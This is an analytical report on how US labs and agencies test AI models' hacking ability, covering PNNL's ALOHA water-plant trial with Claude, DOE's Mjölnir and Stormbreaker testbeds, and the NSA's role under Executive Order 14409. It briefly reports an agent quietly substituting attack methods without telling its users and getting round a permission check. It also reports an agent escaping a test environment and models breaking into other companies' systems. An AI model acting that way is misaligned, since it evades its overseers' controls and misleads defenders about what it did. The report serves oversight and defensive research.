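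The ability to find another way in is impressive, and testers would want to measure it in a test of hacking ability, but it can be a problem in adversary emulation. A defender who wants to know whether a repair stops a particular attack needs a faithful copy of that attack. If the agent substitutes another method without reporting it, the defender may learn about a different attack. The same problem could arise with a leaked playbook from the Conti ransomware group, which the team's cybersecurity researcher, Kristopher Willis, gave as an example of what ALOHA can process. Willis said the playbook contained wrong commands that could help defenders recognise the group. If the agent corrected those commands, the copy would lose that clue.

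### The three hours

The best-known result is that ALOHA took three hours to do work that usually takes weeks, but accounts differ about what the work was. PNNL writes that "defending against" an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, and compares this with the weeks it would normally take to reconstruct such an attack. Anthropic says PNNL's three-hour estimate was for the reconstruction alone. SIGNAL Media reports that ALOHA completed attack sequences of more than 100 steps in that time, which sounds more like running the attack. Anthropic's version is probably the best guide, because it compares times for the same task.

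Nobody has published a timed comparison in which human experts rebuilt the same attack. The estimate of "weeks" seems to come from the experience of people in the field, including ALOHA's developers. Willis gave a similar estimate for the Conti playbook of 20 to 30 days by hand and about an hour with ALOHA. Even if these figures are well off, ALOHA would still be much faster. If an expert needed only one 40-hour week for the water-plant attack, ALOHA's three hours would be about 13 times as fast.

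ALOHA probably saves most of the time in preparation. Truong said a small action might take ALOHA a millisecond and a person several minutes, but at five minutes each, 100 actions would take a person only a little over eight hours. The rest of those weeks must go into choosing tools, filling in details missing from the report and working out why something failed. Criminals who want to copy another group's attack have to do the same work, so such a tool could save them weeks too.

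### A defensive tool without a score

Anthropic supplied Claude for the trial, and PNNL supplied the plant and the people who understood it. Anthropic writes that neither could have done the experiment alone. This seems fair for a whole model plant with its own office network, although PLCBench tested AI agents on purchased industrial controllers without a national laboratory.

PNNL adds that the partnership lets Anthropic's technology undergo "rigorous testing to prevent misuse". Anthropic's national security policy lead, Marina Favaro, says such work feeds into the company's safety processes. PNNL and Anthropic may well have learned something about misuse in private, but their public accounts are about helping defenders.

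Those accounts omit most of what a report on a hands-on cyber test would include, such as the number of attempts, the share that failed and how much people helped the agent. The researchers used tools prepared in advance and had a person guide ALOHA, so the result reflects that combination and not Claude alone. The only failure described in any detail is the one that Claude overcame. PNNL and Anthropic don't report whether the agent disrupted the water treatment. Getting around a Windows permission check is a step on an ordinary computer, so it is little evidence of Claude's skill with pumps and controllers.

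PNNL and Anthropic also don't say whether Claude refused any tasks at the water plant, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in AgentCyberRange, or whether Anthropic relaxed any safeguards. They don't explain how the agent used Claude in an offline environment either. Claude normally runs on large remote servers, so an agent that corrects itself during an attack needs either a controlled connection to those servers or a copy of the model on site.

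The trial used only Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic no longer counted among its frontier models when it described the work. CritBench is much more useful for comparing models, because Keppler and colleagues gave five models the same tasks and published their success rates. But PNNL's simulated plant was far more realistic than CritBench's emulated devices. Ideally, someone would run the same kind of comparison on a plant as realistic as PNNL's.

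PNNL could do this without building anything new. It could choose one attack goal, fix the instructions and tools, forbid further hints, and use readings from the plant to decide whether an attempt succeeded. If each attempt took three hours, 20 attempts by each of three models would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days nonstop, plus time to reset the plant. The computing cost would probably be modest. ALOHA generated about a million tokens in one test, while the British institute allows up to 100 million per attempt, including tokens the model reads.

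Truong told IT Brew (2026) that ALOHA could be especially useful to small organisations, which often can't afford specialists. Its developers next want to use it to check whether software fixes close a security hole. Truong would like to release it as open source, but Willis was more cautious and pointed to the approvals this would require. Caution seems right because, although an open version would help small utilities test themselves, it would also give attackers a ready-made system for turning written reports into working attacks.

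### Mjölnir tests how easily a model can be attacked

Livermore and CESER built Mjölnir to test the AI models that electric utilities increasingly use to plan and run the grid. Attackers might manipulate these models or extract private information from them. Users upload a model to Mjölnir and run various attacks on it, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails.

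Mjölnir is for comparisons such as a grid operator's choice between two models that forecast electricity demand. Suppose that in normal use the first model is off by 2% on average and the second by 3%, but when an attacker slightly alters the temperature readings they rely on, the first model's error rises to 12% and the second's to 5%. The operator might sensibly choose the second model, even though it is slightly less accurate in normal use.

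It wouldn't help anyone find out whether Claude can break into a power company, because in Mjölnir the model is the target.

The need to upload a model also makes Mjölnir awkward for testing frontier models. A utility that uses one over the internet doesn't have the weights, and the developer would be reluctant to hand them over. Mjölnir seems best suited to open-weight models and those that utilities and their suppliers build themselves. The department has not said whether Mjölnir can also test a model that stays on its developer's servers.

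### Stormbreaker tests what an agent can do

Stormbreaker is much closer to a hands-on cyber test. It extends Mjölnir to language models and AI agents in power systems and other operational technology, and users can measure how well an agent defends or attacks such a system. The Department of Energy argues that ordinary benchmarks compare models on a fixed set of tasks and keep everything else the same, but an agent's success also depends on its instructions, its tools and the network it faces.

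Stormbreaker has two main methods for dealing with this. The first, configuration transfer, means changing one or more parts of the set-up and measuring the effect. Suppose testers want to know whether an agent can open a circuit breaker in an emulated substation. They keep the model and the instructions the same, try two sets of tools on two networks, and run each combination 20 times. The numbers here are invented:

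| | General command line only | With added tools for industrial protocols |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Second network | 5 of 20 (25%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The added tools raise the success rate by 45 percentage points on the first network but only 20 on the second. Testers who had used only the first network would have overestimated how much the tools help an attacker on the second.

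But the 25-point difference between the two gains could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 20 points with 20 runs per combination. With 100 runs per combination, the standard error would fall to about 9 points and the same difference would be fairly convincing. The number of runs grows quickly as testers vary more parts. Three models, three sets of instructions, three sets of tools and four networks make 108 combinations, or 2,160 runs at 20 each.

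The effort can be worthwhile. Keppler and colleagues would have badly underestimated GPT-5.1 on CritBench's live tasks if they had given it only a general command line.

In the second method, limit discovery, testers make a task harder until the agent fails. For example, an agent might have to get from an office computer to an industrial controller, with the testers adding a barrier each round. In 20 runs per round, it might succeed 20 times with one barrier, 18 with two, 14 with three, 6 with four and never with five. If the testers define the limit as the point where the agent succeeds half the time, the limit is about midway between three and four barriers, where the success rate falls from 70% to 30%.

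Limit discovery is useful because models improve quickly. A fixed set of tasks can soon become too easy, as CritBench's live tasks did for GPT-5.1 with the right tools, but testers can always add another barrier. They can test defence in a similar way, by hiding an intruder in more and more ordinary network traffic until the agent misses it.

The limit is still an estimate, because 20 failures with five barriers don't prove that the agent can't get through. The order of difficulty can also mislead, since an agent may easily pass a barrier that takes a human expert all day and get stuck on one that people find trivial. Testers would need to try the barriers in different orders before deciding which one stopped the agent.

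### Users and results

Both platforms are for the energy sector. Utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers and research organisations can use Mjölnir, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Stormbreaker is for much the same groups, and organisations can request a demonstration or a joint project by email. The department hasn't published prices, waiting times or rules for accepting users.

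The department also hasn't named any model tested on either platform or published any scores. Livermore may have tried frontier models on Stormbreaker, since it would be odd to build a testbed for AI agents without running capable ones, but there is no public evidence that it has. The department hasn't described the networks that the agents face either, so outsiders can't tell whether they include real controllers or only emulated ones.

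Utilities are natural users of a defensive test because they know their own systems and have to decide which AI tools to buy. They are less able to measure the worst a frontier model could do, because they would normally get the public version, with the developer's filters on.

Because users can change everything, it is also hard to compare their scores. If the government wanted to use Stormbreaker to compare new models, it would need to run every model on at least one standard set-up. It could then vary the tools and networks to see how much the results depend on them.

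### AI-FORTS and its budget

Mjölnir and Stormbreaker belong to a CESER programme called Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems, or AI-FORTS. The Department of Energy divides the programme into three parts: defending energy systems against attackers who use AI, using AI to improve those systems' defences, and protecting the AI that the energy sector itself uses. Stormbreaker fits best in the first part, which includes developing ways to evaluate AI-enabled threats, and Mjölnir fits in the third.

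CESER asked Congress to fund the programme in the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025). CESER planned "a dedicated AI testbed" as part of a $21.5 million line for research on cybersecurity tools. Mjölnir followed about ten months later. In CyberScoop's *CESER chief touts AI projects as congressional Dems point to federal cuts*, CESER's acting director, Alex Fitzsimmons, presents AI-FORTS as a way to keep up with attackers who are investing in AI.

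AI-FORTS has no budget line of its own. The nearest published figure is CESER's total spending on AI, which appears in the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Crosscut*. The other amounts below come from the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*:

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (request) |
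|---|---|---|---|
| CESER's whole budget | $200 million | $190 million | $160.2 million |
| CESER's spending on AI | $33.5 million | $25.5 million | $17.8 million |
| CESER's funding for Livermore, for all purposes | $42.8 million | $22.8 million | $26.1 million |

CESER has said it is moving from traditional cybersecurity research to "AI dominance", but its AI spending is falling faster than its overall budget, and would drop from about 17% of the total in 2025 to 11% in 2027. The number of staff CESER pays for also fell, from 73 to 67. Fitzsimmons told the House that the office had enough people for the new duties Congress was considering. Democrats on the committee were sceptical, since more than 3,500 people had left the Energy Department under the Trump administration.

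This money also pays for work other than testing. In August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories announced four AI-FORTS projects, three of which are defensive tools. CyPhyAI would choose and coordinate responses to an attack on computers and physical equipment. CALYPSO would detect attacks and explain its conclusions to human operators, and GANDALF would use language models to find unusual events in grid data. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes the existing system that GANDALF builds on, which helps utilities find the source of a cyber threat. Only the fourth project, STAISYS, is mainly about building places to test AI, and the AI it would test is part of the energy system under attack.

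These defensive projects could still help with hands-on cyber tests. A tool such as CyPhyAI could act as the live defender that most published tests lack. Testers could run the same attacking agent with the tool on and off to learn about both the agent and the tool.

### No new testing law

None of this work depended on the bills to create AI testing programmes. PNNL paid for ALOHA from its own research funds and used a range that already existed for CISA. CESER paid for Mjölnir and Stormbreaker from its ordinary research budget, though the department also presents Mjölnir as a contribution to the Genesis Mission. Anthropic took part in the water-plant trial voluntarily.

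This was much quicker than waiting for Congress, but nobody has to publish results, test each new frontier model or keep the platforms up to date. The platforms' future depends largely on yearly budgets. For fiscal 2027, CESER plans to develop its AI testbeds further and persuade more companies to use them, with little more than half the AI money it had in 2025.

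## The June 2026 executive order and who now tests models for hacking ability

On 2 June 2026, a month before Livermore's Stormbreaker appeared, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special treatment. It does not mention the Energy Department or the national laboratories. The Commerce Department's CAISI already had agreements with the leading American developers. Other departments therefore had both access to the models and the authority to judge them, and a laboratory could join the government's programme only if one of those departments asked it to.

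### What the order requires

The order gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold a model must pass to be a "covered frontier model". The departments are the Treasury, the Defense Department, acting through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn how its own model scored.

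The NSA's director makes the final determination. Grammatically, this seems to mean choosing the threshold, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) and other accounts take it to include deciding on each model.

| | Designing the tests and the access scheme | Deciding what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | one of three in charge | not named |
| NSA, for the Defense Department | one of three in charge | decides |
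| CISA, for Homeland Security | one of three in charge | consulted |
| National Cyber Director, at the White House | consulted | consulted |
| President's science adviser | consulted | consulted |
| Commerce, through NIST | consulted | not named |
| Energy | not named | not named |

The three departments must coordinate the design with "other agencies, as appropriate", so they could include the Energy Department but don't have to. The passage on the final determination has no similar provision for including other agencies. The science adviser also leads the Genesis Mission, which gives the Energy Department at most an indirect say. The clause closest to the laboratories' own field is about helping local utilities get better cybersecurity tools, and CISA is in charge of that.

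The order doesn't define "benchmarking". It could mean a list of questions, a series of hacking puzzles or a full cyber range, and the order doesn't require industrial equipment. The NSA could therefore decide whether a model is covered without testing whether the model can open a circuit breaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations. The order also doesn't make clear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark.

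### The 30-day window

Under the order, a developer finishing a model that hacks unusually well can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, chosen jointly by the developer and the government, that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The order sets no minimum wait between that release and the public one. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a licensing requirement.

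Although a developer can decline the program, it can't decline the label, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute points out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The NSA would probably have to test an unwilling developer's model after its release, with the filters on, and so might underestimate the model's hacking ability.

An earlier draft of the order specified 90 days. Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" that would let developers comply without delaying their releases. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered two would still meet the order's terms.

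The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. For hacking tests, whether the review is long enough depends on the range used. Under the assumptions in the earlier comparison of ranges, 20 attempts by one model would take a little over two hours on an emulated network and about half a day on real controllers with a simulated process. They would take two weeks on a fully physical rig, or three if something broke. The physical test would just fit within the review period if the rig was free and its staff had settled the connections and safety limits before the model arrived.

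### CAISI before and after the order

CAISI was already testing models before their release. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

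Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called CAISI "the right institutional home" for such work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. But a day before the announcement, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments.

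CAISI became much less visible after the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources on 9 June in reporting that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Three weeks later, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. His letter, in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the NSA and CAISI work together. CAISI's research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and it was Budd's best example of what the public would lose.

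The unit also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, left after four days, reportedly under pressure, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary.

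CAISI has kept its name and still has some role in the process. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that at least three developers had told CAISI and the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the developers to pause that work.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary hacking tests were ready. The official did not immediately explain how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. In OpenAI's case, this happened after an agent escaped a test environment.

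Later that month, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that "we want access to all the models". As Defense One notes, "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the developer's service, run a copy on government computers or test it for security. Kosiba didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model.

The White House told developers in August that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a serious gap, because an attacker can retrain such a model to stop refusing harmful requests. It may also give the laboratories a role, because they can test open-weight models without a developer's consent.

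The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the big companies had read it, that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the group Protect Democracy.

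A month later, Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British AI Security Institute could lose access to new American models, and the public would lose some of the best available evidence of how well those models can hack.

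It is also doubtful that the arrangement is fully voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points to events soon after the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreign users of Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got permission for a broad release in July.

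These events gave every developer a strong reason to cooperate, but they don't prove that the framework is compulsory, because they came before it existed and export controls rest on a separate legal power. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. In practice, this may give the government more power over releases than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would, although Congress has not voted to grant that power.

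### Why these agencies

The order doesn't explain why the White House chose the NSA. The most likely reason is the agency's hacking expertise, which is probably also why Biden's 2024 memorandum gave it the classified cyber tests. The NSA's AI Security Center, now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, advertises a "hacker mindset". VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. That seems too strong, given CAISI's 40 evaluations and the nuclear weapons laboratories' long work with Claude, but it may well be true of secret tests of the most advanced hacking.

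Existing relationships probably mattered too. CAISI had working agreements with the main developers, and the Commerce Department had made it the industry's primary contact for testing. The Energy Department had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, but under the 2024 division of labour Commerce was to negotiate access to models for both departments.

The 60-day deadline also favoured agencies that could start at once. To use a laboratory, officials would have had to choose one, find the money and write a task for its contractor. Stormbreaker, the department's most suitable platform, was not yet public.

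The scare behind the order was also mainly about software rather than power stations. Anthropic's Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Breaking Defense. To measure that ability, testers need programs to attack and people who know how to exploit them, and a full-scale power grid would add almost nothing. A grid would help them test what an attacker could do after getting in, but the order does not cover that.

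### One agency as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside government to catch mistakes. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model is over the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria.

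Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA is also experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. These experiments should make the NSA a better tester, but they also mean that the agency may want to do its own hacking with the models it judges.

Mistakes are most likely when a model's true success rate is near the threshold. Suppose a model is covered if it takes over a test network in at least half of its attempts, and one model's true success rate is 40%. In ten attempts, it would have about a 37% chance of succeeding five or more times, in which case the NSA would wrongly label it as covered. With 100 attempts, the chance of this error falls below 3%.

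Repeating a test doesn't correct a flawed set-up. Testers who left out the industrial-protocol tools that helped GPT-5.1 so much on CritBench would keep getting a misleading score. A second team with its own set-up would be much more likely to notice the problem.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed such a check on 9 October 2026. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These centres are outside organisations that work for the government under special agreements. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order sets no such criteria.

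The federation names four suitable centres:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four work under Defense Department contracts, and none belongs to the Energy Department. This is a little surprising, because the Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories are also federally funded research and development centres. The most likely reason is that the Defense Department can more easily appoint centres it already pays. The federation introduces its list with "such as", so it doesn't rule out the laboratories.

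They might struggle, though, to meet the federation's main condition that an assessor should not depend on money from the developers it judges. The four centres' agreements restrict outside work, but the Energy Department's laboratories accept paid projects from companies, and several have AI developers as research partners. Los Alamos, for example, runs one of OpenAI's models on Venado, so it would be an awkward choice to assess OpenAI's next model.

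However, the four centres are not very independent of the NSA. The federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, and those relationships would help the centres start quickly. But a centre under contract to the Defense Department may be more reluctant than a laboratory under another department to tell the NSA that its benchmark is flawed.

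The federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The 30-day limit would still be a problem if the assessor began only after the NSA had finished, so both would probably have to test the model at the same time.

### How a laboratory could take part

The NSA, CISA or CAISI could hire a laboratory to build or run some of the tests. The order doesn't need to name the laboratories for an agency to do this. The main obstacle is money, because the agency would normally have to pay the full cost and the order provides no new funds.

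CISA could do this most easily because it already has a suitable range, including the model water plant that Claude attacked. It could ask Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to repeat the exercise with each covered model, using the same instructions each time and scoring the results. If a model succeeded, Idaho National Laboratory could try the same kind of attack on full-scale grid equipment.

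A laboratory could also check another agency's results. Its engineers might examine whether the NSA's simulated controllers behave like real ones, or repeat a few tests with different tools. The TRAINS taskforce's experts regularly comment on CAISI's evaluations, so laboratories that joined the taskforce could raise any doubts there even without running a range test of their own.

The White House's memorandum NSPM-11, signed the same week, did little to involve the laboratories. It required the Defense Department, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days, by 3 October. It gave the Energy Department no part in that task.

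The NSA's web page for its security centre includes the question of how "industry, national labs, and academia" can become partners, which suggests the NSA would welcome the laboratories' help. But no public document shows a laboratory running, hosting or checking a hacking test under Executive Order 14409. A laboratory could already be doing so without the public knowing, because the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished.
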